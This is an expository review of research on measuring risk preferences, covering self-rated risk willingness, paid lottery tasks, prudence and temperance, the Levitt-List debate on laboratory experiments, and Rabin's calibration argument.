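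To test whether these memories contain real information, nine readers guessed the ratings from the texts alone, with three readers per text. The correlation between their average guess and the actual rating was 0.27, although half the texts had about ten words or fewer. Some clues were not obvious. For example, people who listed investments as a risk tended to rate themselves as *less* willing to take risks, and the readers guessed this correctly.

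The correlation of 0.27 shows that the ratings are related to what people remember doing, but not that the memories produced the ratings. Respondents gave their ratings before their reasons, so they may have looked for examples to fit an answer they had given on impulse. Much of the readers' success also came from the list of recent risks. Among people who had only explained their rating, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18, though they had also written very little.

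### Informative or circular?

If people infer their willingness to take risks from what they have done, a link between their self-rating and their behaviour may be circular. A smoker might think "I smoke, so I must be a risk-taker" and choose a higher rating. The rating would then predict smoking only because the smoker had based it on smoking.

This doesn't seem to happen often with smoking, since hardly anyone mentioned it. It is a greater concern for behaviours that people did mention, such as investments and career decisions. But circularity would lead to higher ratings among people who think of their investments, and those who listed investments gave lower ones. Perhaps a person has to be fairly cautious for an investment to come to mind as one of their biggest risks.

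A rating based on past behaviour can still predict future behaviour, because people tend to keep doing what they did before. Suppose the rating has a correlation of 0.2 with a behaviour today, only because people base their rating on that behaviour, and today's behaviour has a correlation of 0.8 with the same behaviour in five years. The rating will then have a correlation of 0.16 with the later behaviour, but it won't improve a prediction made by someone who already knows what the person does today. If the rating reflects a broader trait, it should also help predict who will take up something new.

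The best test is therefore to follow people who haven't yet started the behaviour. Caliendo and colleagues did this for self-employment and found that the ratings helped to predict it, although some people may already have been planning a business when they gave their ratings. A similar study of smoking could collect teenagers' ratings before any of them smoke. Following them for several years would also reduce the influence of short-term plans.

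A second design would change the behaviour and see whether the rating changes too. Researchers could offer a random half of a group of smokers help with quitting and ask everyone the general risk question a year later. If more people in that half had quit and their average rating was lower than the other half's, smoking probably contributes to the rating. Islam and Drobner used this kind of design in an experiment that Lewis (2026) describes in *Thinking about Issues*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they randomly varied how much people stood to gain from visiting a café. Those with more to gain went more often and played down the risk, even before they went.

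That experiment measured beliefs about danger, not willingness to take risks, but it suggests that circularity could also work in the opposite direction. A smoker who has convinced himself that smoking is fairly safe won't count it as a risk and may give himself a lower rating. The observed link between the rating and smoking would then be weaker than the true one.

A cheaper test is to vary the order of the questions. If smokers give higher ratings just after being asked about smoking, some of the link comes from people trying to be consistent. Official records, such as those in the Dutch study, avoid this problem but don't rule out circularity, because people know whether they own shares and can consider this when they rate themselves.

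### Are paid choices the right standard?

Chapman and colleagues say that their conclusions rest on treating paid choices as the "gold standard" for measuring preferences. Paid choices are a reasonable starting point because a certainty equivalent has a clear meaning in economic theory, and 10 euros is the same amount to everyone who faces the choice, whereas one person's 7 on a survey scale may be another's 5. Experimental validation also relies on this standard, so it is fair to judge validated questions by it.

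But paid lottery choices are an unreliable standard for risk preferences. Different lottery tasks often rank the same people differently, so a question that matches one task may not match another. The test that Chapman and colleagues used also can't show which measure is at fault, because a low correlation shows only that the two differ. If researchers took the self-rating as the standard instead, the same low correlation would mean that nearly everything in the paid choices was a "confounding factor".

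Behaviour outside the study is a more neutral test, and self-ratings predict it better. In the larger Dutch study, they predicted far more than the paid tasks did. Kosfeld and colleagues likewise found that survey measures better predicted differences between individuals, such as whether they smoked or had investments. Paid measures seemed better at explaining differences between countries, but with only six countries this could easily be chance. Kosfeld and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which kind of measure is better.

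Predicting behaviour can't be the only test of a measure of risk preference. Asking people whether they smoke would predict smoking better than any question about risk, but it wouldn't measure their risk preference. A rating that goes up with smoking, exercise and newspaper reading may partly have the same problem. It could be a useful predictor but a poor guide to why people behave as they do, which matters if a government wants to know how they would respond to a new tax or insurance scheme.

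A self-rating is therefore the better choice for forecasting who will buy shares or start a business, but a hypothetical lottery is a much closer substitute for a paid one. The Global Preference Survey combines the two measures in one score, and its public data contain only that score, so other researchers can't check which measure accounts for a given result.

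## Do prudence, temperance and other attitudes predict better than risk aversion?

Most lottery tasks measure only risk aversion, which is how much people dislike a wider spread of payoffs. In economic theory, other attitudes determine how much someone saves for a bad year or spends on preventing an accident. If the theory is right, a task could measure risk aversion perfectly and still predict these decisions badly.

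Saving is the clearest case. Someone deciding how much to save compares the value of an extra euro today with that of an extra euro next year. Suppose next year's income becomes less certain but its average stays the same. A risk-averse person dislikes the added uncertainty, but has a reason to save more only if it makes an extra euro next year more valuable.

If utility is the logarithm of income x, an extra euro adds about 1/x to utility. With a certain income of 100, that is 0.0100. If income is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the average of 1/80 and 1/120 is 0.0104, so the person saves more. With the utility function x − x²/400, an extra euro adds about 1 − x/200, which averages 0.5 in both cases. A person with this utility function is also risk averse, but doesn't save more when income becomes uncertain.

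### Prudence and temperance

The first person is prudent and the second is not. Under expected utility theory, prudence means the third derivative of the utility function is positive, so the value of an extra euro falls quickly at low incomes and more slowly at high ones. Temperance means the fourth derivative is negative. In 2006, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger devised simple choices that also reveal both attitudes.

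Suppose a person will have either 60 or 100 euros, with equal probability, and must accept a fair gamble to win or lose 20 euros in one of these cases. A prudent person takes the gamble when they have 100 euros, because they then have more money to absorb a loss.

| Where the gamble goes | Possible amounts | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 100 (prudent) | 60 (50%), 80 (25%), 120 (25%) | 80 | 600 | +0.82 |
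| At 60 (imprudent) | 40 (25%), 80 (25%), 100 (50%) | 80 | 600 | −0.82 |

Both rows have a variance of ½ × 20² + ¼ × 0² + ¼ × 40² = 600. The arrangements are mirror images around their mean of 80, so they differ only in skew, with the extreme outcome being high in the prudent arrangement and low in the other. Someone who cares only about the mean and variance would be indifferent between them.

The person with a ρ of 0.37 from earlier sections values the first arrangement at about 78.72 euros and the second at about 78.36, a difference of 36 cents. Under constant relative risk aversion, everyone who is risk averse is also prudent, and the usual coefficient of relative prudence is ρ + 1. A researcher who estimates only ρ therefore can't find people who have one attitude without the other.

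Temperance is a preference for facing two unavoidable gambles separately rather than together. Suppose a person has 90 euros and must accept two independent gambles, each of which adds or subtracts 30 euros with equal probability. A coin toss decides when each gamble applies. If one applies on heads and the other on tails, the person ends up with 60 or 120 euros. If both apply on tails, the person has a 75% chance of ending up with 90 euros and a 12.5% chance each of 30 and 150. Both arrangements have a mean of 90, a variance of 900 and no skew. A temperate person prefers the first because it rules out the extreme outcomes of 30 and 150.

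In theory, temperate people hold fewer risky investments when they already face other risks, such as an uncertain income. Theory also predicts that prudent people spend less on prevention when they pay for it at the same time as the possible loss, because they would rather keep the money in case the loss happens anyway. They spend more when they pay now to prevent a later loss.

### The savings of Dutch adults

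In *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011) gave choices like these to 3,457 members of the Dutch panel that Charness and colleagues later used. Participants made five choices between a lottery and a sure amount, five that tested for prudence and five that tested for temperance. About 40% had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their choices, and the others made hypothetical choices. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly when the stakes were the same.

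On average, participants made 3.4 safe choices, 3.5 prudent ones and 3.0 temperate ones. The table uses estimates from the working-paper version of the study to show how their finances differed with each additional prudent or temperate choice. The basic controls include age, gender and the other two attitudes. The full controls add income, education, home ownership and other characteristics. The correlations are approximate and come from the basic regressions.

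| Outcome | Attitude | Basic controls | Full controls | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a savings account (81% do) | Prudence | +1.7 points | +1.3 points | 0.07 |
| Has unpaid credit card debt (4.5% do) | Prudence | −0.5 points | −0.4 points | −0.05 |
| Wealth | Prudence | +20% | +12% | 0.07 |
| Has risky investments (19% do) | Temperance | −1.1 points | −0.9 points | −0.05 |

All four links are significant at the 5% level with the basic controls, but only the link with savings accounts remains significant with the full controls. The 2014 published version of *Higher order risk attitudes, demographics, and financial decisions* also links prudence to saving and temperance to less risky portfolios.

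These links are about as weak as those between the SOEP's general question and shareholding or smoking. In the same regressions, risk aversion wasn't significantly linked to any of the four outcomes, but that doesn't show that prudence predicts better. Each prudent choice was associated with 20% more wealth and each safe choice with 8% more. The standard errors were about 7 points for both, so the difference could easily be chance. When Noussair and colleagues left out the other two attitudes, risk aversion did predict wealth, at 13% more per safe choice.

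Some of the link with prudence may also reflect how well people understood the task. Someone choosing at random makes 2.5 prudent choices on average, fewer than the typical participant, so people who are confused can look less prudent. Better-educated participants made more prudent choices, as did students who scored higher on a short reasoning test in a separate group of 109. People who find such tasks easy may also manage their money better. Controlling for education, income and other characteristics reduced the estimated effect of prudence on wealth by about 40%.

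### How Schneider and Sutter measured pupils' attitudes

Schneider and Sutter tested prudence and temperance against a much wider range of behaviour. Their participants were 658 pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18, from randomly selected classes at four German schools. Fewer than 5% of parents withheld consent. Pupils could earn at most 120% of the weekly pocket money that the German government recommends for their age.

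Instead of asking pupils where they would put a gamble, the researchers estimated each pupil's utility function from 18 choices between a sure amount and a 50/50 lottery, with payoffs in an experimental currency called taler:

1. The pupil chooses between a sure 70 taler and an equal chance of 0 or 140. If the pupil picks the lottery, the next sure amount is higher. Otherwise it is lower. After three choices, the researchers take the midpoint of the remaining range as the certainty equivalent.
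2. Suppose that this is 61.25 taler. Setting the utility of 0 taler to 0 and that of 140 to 1, the utility of 61.25 must be ½.
3. The next lottery pays 0 or 61.25, and its certainty equivalent has a utility of ¼. The one after that pays 61.25 or 140, which gives a point with a utility of ¾. Three more lotteries fill the widest gaps.
4. A computer program fits a smooth curve to these six points and the two endpoints. It repeatedly leaves out two points and picks the amount of smoothing that best predicts them.
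5. The researchers average each derivative of the curve over 1,000 amounts and divide by the average slope. This gives −U″/U′ for risk aversion, U‴/U′ for prudence and −U⁗/U′ for temperance.

A single 50/50 lottery reveals nothing about prudence, which depends on how a pupil's choices change as the amounts grow. If r stands for −U″/U′, differentiating it gives:

prudence = r² − (change in r per extra taler)

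A pupil who becomes less risk averse as the amounts increase is therefore prudent. Schneider and Sutter also used this formula to calculate a simpler measure of prudence directly from the first three certainty equivalents.

By the main measures, 70% of pupils were risk averse, 67% prudent and 57% temperate. Risk aversion has a correlation of 0.56 with prudence and 0.87 with temperance, so temperance and risk aversion are hard to tell apart. The temperance measure also depends on a fourth derivative, and eight points are few for estimating one.

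### Which behaviours the three attitudes predicted

After making the choices, pupils answered questions about their everyday behaviour, and the researchers combined the answers into 11 indices. The questions covered, for example, whether pupils check their phone during family meals, how much of a 50-euro gift they would save, whether they pack food for long journeys (short-term prevention), and whether they work for good grades to keep their options open (long-term prevention). Planning refers to how much extra time they allow when something, such as the material for a test, becomes less certain.

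The next table shows by how many standard deviations each index changes when an attitude is one standard deviation stronger. The first three columns of results come from joint regressions and the last from separate ones. All the regressions control for age, gender, cognitive ability, patience, grades and family background. Figures in bold are significant at the 5% level.

| Behaviour | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance | SOEP general question |
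|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy behaviour | 0.02 | **−0.14** | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Addictive behaviour | 0.01 | **−0.15** | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Smartphone addiction | −0.02 | **−0.16** | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Saving | 0.10 | 0.06 | **0.09** | −0.06 |
| Risky investment | −0.07 | −0.05 | **−0.03** | **0.14** |
| Insurance | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Short-term prevention | 0.12 | **−0.12** | 0.02 | **0.17** |
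| Long-term prevention | **0.17** | 0.01 | **0.08** | −0.03 |
| Eco-friendly behaviour | **0.20** | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Cautious planning | −0.06 | 0.03 | **0.17** | **−0.08** |
| Preference for competitive income | **−0.07** | **0.05** | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The health results are the most convincing. Prudent pupils reported fewer unhealthy behaviours, especially excessive phone use. An effect of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation, which is small but more than most paid tasks explain. Risk aversion didn't predict health behaviour even when Schneider and Sutter used it alone. The simpler measure of prudence gave similar results to the main one. But the three health indices overlap, so they amount to one finding.

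Theory predicted the results only moderately well. Prudence was significant for five of the ten indices that theory linked to it, including the three on health. Prudent pupils did less short-term prevention, as theory predicts, but did not do more long-term prevention. Temperance, rather than prudence, predicted planning.

Three attitudes and 11 indices give 33 estimates, of which one or two should be significant by chance. Twelve are significant, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. After a strict correction for 33 tests, only prudence's links with health and short-term prevention and temperance's link with planning would remain significant, and none of the financial links would.

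The link between temperance and risky investments is particularly doubtful. Its coefficient is only −0.03, half the size of the one for risk aversion. It is significant because its standard error is 0.016, whereas about 0.04 would be normal for 658 pupils. Schneider and Sutter allowed for similarities between pupils in the same session, and standard errors calculated this way can be too small when there are few sessions. With a standard error of 0.04, this link would be indistinguishable from zero, while the health links would still be clear.

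In each regression, the researchers kept one attitude intact, usually the one theory favoured, and removed from the others any variation they shared with it. Any effect the attitudes share therefore counts in favour of the theory. They got similar results without this step, but those estimates are imprecise because the attitudes overlap so much.

### Noise, strategic choices and young participants

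Pupils could in principle have earned more by answering untruthfully. Suppose a pupil values the first lottery at 65 taler. A truthful pupil would take the sure 70, then choose the lottery over 35 and over 52.5, and would earn 70 taler on average whichever choice counted for payment. A pupil who chose the lottery first would instead be offered a sure 105 and then a sure 87.5, and taking both would raise the average to 87.5. The recorded certainty equivalent would then be 78.75 instead of 61.25, so a risk-averse pupil would look risk loving.

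Schneider and Sutter's *Supplemental Appendix to Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* checks whether pupils chose strategically. Only one pupil followed the strategic path in all six lotteries, and it became less common as the task went on, even though pupils had more opportunity to discover it. Strategic choices are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

Ordinary mistakes are a bigger concern. In a simulation, the researchers added random errors to the certainty equivalents, and the resulting measures still correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true ones. They call this amount of noise "arguably exaggerated", but a correlation of 0.99 implies a reliability of 0.98, meaning that only 2% of the variation is error, whereas Perez and colleagues found that about half of the variation in paid tasks is error. The pupils did the tasks only once, so the measures' reliability can't be estimated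 directly. A mistake on the first lottery also affects later ones, because the answer sets their prizes.

The researchers tried to correct for error in risk aversion with Gillen and colleagues' method, using their main and simple measures as the two measurements. Both measures come from the same choices, though, so if a pupil misread a lottery, both would be wrong. Random error would usually weaken the link between prudence and health rather than create it, but it makes it harder to tell which of two overlapping attitudes is responsible.

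The behaviour is all self-reported, and some pupils may have understated their bad habits. They could hardly have adjusted their answers about phones to match their prudence, because they couldn't have worked out how prudent they were from their own choices. For financial decisions, age is the greater limitation. As Schneider and Sutter acknowledge, a pupil's bicycle insurance or occasional bet is a poor stand-in for an adult's pension or share portfolio.

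### Do self-ratings also measure prudence?

Schneider and Sutter argue that self-ratings predict behaviour partly because they also reflect prudence and temperance. As evidence, they report that pupils' answers to the SOEP's general question correlated at −0.27 with both risk aversion and the simpler measure of prudence. These two measures correlate at 0.59 with each other, which implies that each has a separate link of about −0.17 with the self-rating.

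The main measures support the argument less clearly. In a joint regression, the researchers report coefficients of −0.44 for risk aversion, −0.20 for prudence and −0.09 for temperance, and conclude that prudence contributes even after controlling for risk aversion. But risk aversion alone has a correlation of only −0.27 with the rating, so the −0.44 seems to be for risk aversion after they had removed its overlap with the other attitudes. If they did not adjust prudence in the same way, as they usually didn't, the −0.20 still includes everything prudence shares with risk aversion. Prudence's separate link with the rating would then be only about −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

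Self-ratings also didn't predict much better than the simple measure of risk aversion. At the 10% significance level, the general question predicted six of the 11 indices and risk aversion predicted four. At the 5% level, each predicted three.

When Schneider and Sutter controlled for prudence and temperance, the self-rating no longer significantly predicted health behaviour. That link had been significant only at the 10% level, so a slight drop in the estimate was enough to make it insignificant. Multiplying the self-rating's correlation with prudence by prudence's link with health suggests that prudence accounts for roughly 0.03 of the original estimate of 0.08. For risky investments, temperance could account for less than 0.01 of the original 0.14, though they describe the change in that estimate as notable.

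Schneider and Sutter's supplemental appendix also simulates self-ratings that mix risk aversion, prudence and noise, and behaviour that depends only on prudence and unrelated influences. In the simulation, the rating predicts behaviour weakly, with a correlation of 0.08, and risk aversion doesn't predict behaviour at all, even though it correlates with prudence at 0.53. This shows that their explanation is possible, but a rating that reflected how active people are could produce the same pattern.

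In one review of earlier research, self-ratings predicted financial behaviour in about two thirds of the eight or nine results, while paid measures of risk aversion predicted it in only 1 of 30. But 12 of those 30 results come from Charness and colleagues' study, which was too small to detect weak links. Self-ratings probably measure prudence in part, but these results don't show that prudence is the main reason self-ratings predict behaviour.

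### Probability weighting, losses and unknown odds

People who overweight small probabilities may put too much money into a few shares with a slim chance of a huge gain. Schneider and Sutter cite a 2021 study by Dimmock and colleagues that linked probability weighting to poorly diversified household portfolios. Charness and colleagues found no link between probability weighting and household finances, but they asked how much people had in risky investments, not how well they had diversified.

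Probability weighting is unlikely to explain the pupils' results, because every lottery had 50/50 odds. Across 19 earlier studies, people typically treated a 50% chance as about 48%. When Schneider and Sutter allowed for differences between pupils in this weighting, prudence still predicted health behaviour, but temperance no longer predicted risky investments.

Loss aversion could keep people from owning shares, because share prices often fall and loss-averse people feel losses more strongly than gains. Holt and Laury's list and Eckel and Grossman's lotteries involve only gains, so their failure to predict investments is little evidence about whether loss aversion matters. The pupils faced only gains too, although some may have regarded anything below the sure amount as a loss. A pupil whose choices depended only on avoiding such losses would have repeated the same sequence for all six lotteries,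 and only 31 pupils did so. This test is demanding, though, because a loss-averse pupil who made a single mistake would fail it.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, may matter for insurance that covers only some losses. In a 2019 study of African farmers, Bryan concludes that ambiguity aversion reduces the impact of such insurance. A farmer who can't judge how often a policy will fail to pay may see buying it as another risk.

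## Should behaviour in the laboratory carry over to real decisions at all?

Lottery tasks predict real behaviour only modestly better when researchers correct for measurement error and add attitudes such as prudence. Perhaps it was unreasonable to expect more, since choosing between small gambles in a laboratory is very different from choosing a pension or a job. Economists have argued for about two decades over how much such differences matter, mostly when discussing experiments on generosity and trust.

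### The case for caution

The best-known argument comes from Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* It has four steps:

1. People care about money, but also about doing what they think is right.
2. The weight they give to each depends on the situation, including who is watching, how much money is at stake and which social norms apply.
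3. Laboratories are unusual in these respects. Participants know that a researcher is recording their choices, the sums are usually small, and people interpret an unfamiliar task in the light of their own experience.
4. Behaviour in the laboratory will therefore differ from behaviour elsewhere, and researchers need a theory of the differences before they can generalise.

Levitt and List write a person's utility as the sum of a moral part and a wealth part:

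U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is the degree of scrutiny. Scrutiny appears only in the moral part.

There is good evidence that generosity depends on the situation. In one experiment that Levitt and List describe, 46% of people who could share 10 dollars with a stranger gave away at least 3 dollars, but only 16% did so when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Other researchers' results cast doubt on this finding. In another experiment, raising the sum from 10 to 100 dollars cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the total. List found that sports-card dealers rewarded generous buyers with better cards when they knew they were in an experiment. At a trade show, where they didn't know they were being studied, they mostly did so only if their reputation was at stake.

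This evidence has little bearing on lotteries, because choosing a gamble seldom raises a moral question. Levitt and List acknowledge that when someone chooses between a stock index and a bond index, the moral part of their model drops out, leaving an ordinary model of wealth. Their companion paper, *On the generalizability of lab behaviour to the field*, extends the argument to situations without a moral conflict. For risk, the serious concerns are the stakes, the context and who takes part.

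### The replies

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, object to the idea that field data are better because they are more realistic. They describe any outcome Y as a function of all its causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

An experiment changes one cause of an outcome Y, call it X₁, and holds the other causes fixed. The effect of X₁ usually depends on the levels at which the other causes are fixed. It is the same everywhere only if X₁ makes a separate, linear contribution to Y, and in that case researchers can measure it as well in a laboratory as at a trade show. Otherwise, a result from sports-card dealers is not necessarily a better guide to car buyers than a result from students.

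Falk and Heckman also respond to the specific concerns about stakes and scrutiny. In one experiment, people still rewarded generosity when the stakes equalled three months' income. Scrutiny isn't unique to laboratories, since people make many everyday decisions in front of others. Experimenters can also vary both stakes and scrutiny to test whether they matter. Levitt and List agree that researchers should be just as cautious about generalising from field data, so the two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests.

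Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, replied that many experiments don't need to generalise to any particular setting. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises his view as being that external validity is crucial for experiments meant to guide policy but not for those meant to uncover general principles. He also argued that there is no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a specific setting fail to generalise to it. Kessler and Vesterlund think that even when an experiment tests a general principle, the direction of the effect should hold outside the laboratory, though its size may differ. For example, if adding bidders raises prices in a laboratory auction, it should also raise them in other auctions.

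These arguments are good defences of experiments that test the effect of changing something, but they defend lottery tasks less well. A researcher who uses a lottery task to forecast who will buy shares is claiming that its results generalise to that decision, whereas Camerer says many experiments aren't meant to generalise in this way. Getting the direction right is also a low standard for a forecast, since a correlation of 0.05 would meet it.

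List (2026) has since defended laboratories himself, arguing in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* that they are especially useful for measuring quantities such as ρ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. In Holt and Laury's task, the experimenter sets the odds and prizes and tells participants what they are, whereas someone who estimates ρ from real insurance purchases has to assume that customers know the odds. According to List, the drawback of this control is that participants face an artificial situation, know they are being studied and have chosen to take part.

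He adds that policies involving risk require "r itself", his notation for ρ. The ρ people show in small gambles is helpful here only if it also governs their large decisions. According to a well-known argument, it can't, at least in the standard version of expected utility theory.

### Rabin's calibration argument

In the standard version of expected utility theory, utility depends only on a person's total wealth. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, considers someone who would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 110, however rich or poor they were. Many people would probably refuse that bet. If this person's utility function is concave, meaning each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, they must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 1,000 dollars or gain any sum, however large.

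Suppose we divide wealth into blocks of 110 dollars, and the block just below the person's current wealth is worth 110 units of utility, or an average of 1 unit per dollar.

1. Refusing the bet means that gaining 110 dollars is worth no more than losing 100 dollars costs. The last 100 dollars of current wealth are worth at most 100 units, so the next 110 dollars are also worth at most 100.
2. The person would still refuse the bet after becoming 110 dollars richer. By the same reasoning, the following 110 dollars are worth at most 10/11 of 100 units, or about 91. Each further block is worth at most 10/11 of the one before.
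3. These amounts shrink so fast that they have a finite total: 100 + 91 + 83 + … = 1,100 units. No prize, however large, can be worth more.
4. In the other direction, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it, so successive losses of 110 dollars cost at least 110, 121, 133 units and so on. Losing 1,000 dollars costs at least 1,490 units.

The loss outweighs any possible gain, so the person must refuse. Nothing in the argument depends on a particular formula for utility. Rabin gives many similar examples, including these:

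| 50-50 bet refused at every level of wealth | 50-50 bet the person must then refuse |
|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | Lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | Lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

Almost nobody would refuse the bets on the right. Rabin concludes that the declining value of each extra dollar can't explain why people avoid small risks. According to expected utility theory, people should be almost risk neutral when only 10, 100 or even 1,000 dollars are at stake.

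The same problem affects estimates of ρ. A person who values a 50% chance of 300 euros at 100 euros has a ρ of 0.37 if they consider the lottery on its own. If they have 100,000 euros and consider their total wealth, the same choice implies a ρ of about 480. They would then refuse any bet with a 50% chance of losing 145 euros, however much they could win. Someone with 100,000 euros and a ρ of 0.37 over total wealth would value the lottery at about 149.96 euros, 4 cents below its average payoff.

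So an economist can't put a ρ of 0.37 from a lottery task into a model of retirement savings in which utility depends on total wealth. That ρ measures how a person treats a prize of a few hundred euros when they ignore everything else they own.

### Ways out of the paradox

One objection is that Rabin assumes a person would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth. Nobody has observed this, and researchers usually infer it from refusals by many people with different amounts of money. But Rabin shows that a weaker assumption also has strange consequences. If someone refuses a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 105 whenever they have less than 350,000 dollars, then at 340,000 they must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 4,000 dollars or gain 635,670.

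In *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes* (Lipman and Attema, 2019), 201 Dutch students considered hypothetical bets on hours of life, lives saved and similar outcomes. The small bets offered a gain of 11 or a loss of 10, and the large ones a gain of 10,000 or a loss of 100. Depending on the scenario, between 43% and 64% of students refused the small bet but accepted the large one, which contradicts expected utility theory if they would also refuse the small bet at other levels of health. Most of the others accepted both bets, so the paradox doesn't arise for them. The study therefore supports Rabin's description of many people but not everyone, and only for hypothetical choices.

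Economists can also keep expected utility but apply it to the prize instead of total wealth, as they implicitly do when they estimate ρ from lottery tasks. This removes the contradiction, but they then need to explain which money people take into account and when, because someone deciding how to invest their life savings can hardly ignore their wealth.

Rabin favours loss aversion as an explanation. Suppose a person gives losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains. They will refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain 200, because the loss counts as 225, but will risk 1,000 dollars at the same odds for any gain above 2,250. People also tend to judge gambles one at a time. Many would refuse the 100-dollar bet if offered it once, yet a hundred such bets together have an average profit of 5,000 dollars and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. An investor who checks share prices every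 day may likewise be judging each day's gain or loss separately.

People who are more careful with 10 euros could still tend to be more careful with 10,000. But if loss aversion drives the small decisions and the declining value of each extra euro drives the large ones, theory gives no strong reason to expect this.

### Are people consistent across real risks?

If people who take risks with their savings are cautious about insurance and work, no single measure of risk preference can predict all three kinds of decision, however well it captures behaviour in the laboratory. Data on real choices in these areas can therefore show how accurately a laboratory measure can reasonably be expected to predict them.

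In *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) studied the deductibles that American households chose for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays. Suppose that lowering it from $500 to $250 costs an extra $30 a year, and a household has a 5% chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saves only $12.50 on average, so a household that pays for it must be fairly risk averse. The researchers estimated each household's chance of a claim and tested whether the same degree of risk aversion could explain all its choices. They rejected that hypothesis, and many households seemed more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

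That test is demanding because it requires the same amount of risk aversion in each decision. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) mainly tested whether people kept the same rank in risk aversion relative to others. They studied employees at the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose their level of cover in five kinds of insurance and how to invest their 401(k) pension savings. Employees who chose more cover than their colleagues in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the others too. The link between insurance and pension investments was considerably weaker. The researchers estimated that at most about 30% of employees made choices that could be consistent across all six decisions.

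These two studies are compatible, since everyone could be more cautious about homes than cars and still keep the same rank relative to others. The Alcoa results are more relevant for prediction and are encouraging for insurance, but part of the agreement may come from the format. Someone who always picks the most generous plan on a form will look consistent whatever their attitude to risk.

The Dutch panel is less encouraging. Charness and colleagues calculated the correlations among the six field behaviours that their risk measures had failed to predict, and the highest was only 0.17. The next table lists the seven correlations that were significant at the 5% level. Its last column is based on the researchers' expectations that risk-averse people save more, buy more insurance, and are less likely to hold risky investments or investment property, choose a voluntary deductible or be self-employed.

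| Pair of behaviours | Correlation | Sign expected from risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| Investment property and financial insurance | 0.17 | negative |
| Financial insurance and self-employment | 0.15 | negative |
| Savings and risky investments | 0.14 | negative |
| Savings and investment property | 0.13 | negative |
| Risky investments and voluntary deductible | 0.11 | positive |
| Savings and financial insurance | 0.10 | positive |
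| Investment property and self-employment | 0.09 | positive |

The four strongest correlations all have the opposite sign to the one a general willingness to take risks would produce. If every behaviour is scored so that a higher number means more risk, the average of all 15 correlations is almost exactly zero. Such a willingness doesn't seem to be the main thing connecting these behaviours.

Wealth is a more likely explanation. Wealthier people have more savings, investments and property. The "financial insurance" in the study consists of products such as life annuities and endowment policies, which are partly ways of saving, and self-employed people may buy them because they have no employer's pension. Wealth could also hide a real effect of risk preference, because it raises both savings and risky investments, while a greater willingness to take risks should raise risky investments and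 lower savings. The correlations are also low partly because some outcomes, such as self-employment, are rare and recorded only as yes or no. People may therefore still have a consistent attitude to risk, but correlations this low limit how well one measure could predict all of these behaviours.

That limit can be calculated. Suppose there are k behaviours with an average correlation of c between them. The average correlation r of any single measure with those behaviours can't exceed:

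r = √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

With six behaviours and a c of about zero, the maximum is 0.40. Even the sum of the six behaviours would do no better. A measure designed for one behaviour doesn't face this limit, which is a good reason to ask people about financial risk when the aim is to predict how they invest.

### Other reasons for a gap

Charness and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might choose differently in a study than elsewhere, though they could test few of these reasons directly.

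People may disagree about the odds of real risks, such as a fall in share prices. In a standard model of investment, the share of wealth a person should put into the stock market is the extra return they expect, divided by ρ times the variance of returns. With a ρ of 3 and a standard deviation of 20%, someone who expects an extra 6% a year should invest half their wealth, and someone who expects 3% should invest a quarter. Halving the expected extra return therefore has the same effect as doubling ρ. A person who expects no extra return should own no shares, however little they mind risk.

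Charness and colleagues cite research by Weber and Hsee in which perceptions of risk differed widely between cultures, while attitudes towards the perceived risk were much more stable. This is some evidence that beliefs are important, though they could matter less for differences between people in one country. Beliefs might also explain some of the inconsistency in car and home insurance. In the example above, a household that put its chance of a claim at 12% instead of 5% would expect to save 30 dollars with the lower deductible, so it could choose that deductible without being risk averse.

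People's attitudes to risk may also differ between areas of life. Charness and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the SOEP's finance question predicted financial behaviour no better than the general question did. But their sample was too small for that comparison to be informative. In the much larger German sample, the finance question predicted shareholding far better than the general one did. Insurance and pension choices at Alcoa were also only weakly related, which suggests separate attitudes. Studies that tried to use separate attitudes to explain why lottery tasks give different results have had mixed success, so these attitudes seem to matter more for real behaviour than for laboratory choices.

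Advice is another possible cause of the gap between laboratory and real decisions. Levitt and List point out that people in a laboratory can't consult friends or experts. Outside it, 56% of American households seek advice from financial professionals, according to a figure cited by Charness and colleagues. If clients follow this advice, their portfolios will partly reflect the adviser's views. But the figure doesn't show how often clients follow the advice, and a good adviser would take their attitude to risk into account.

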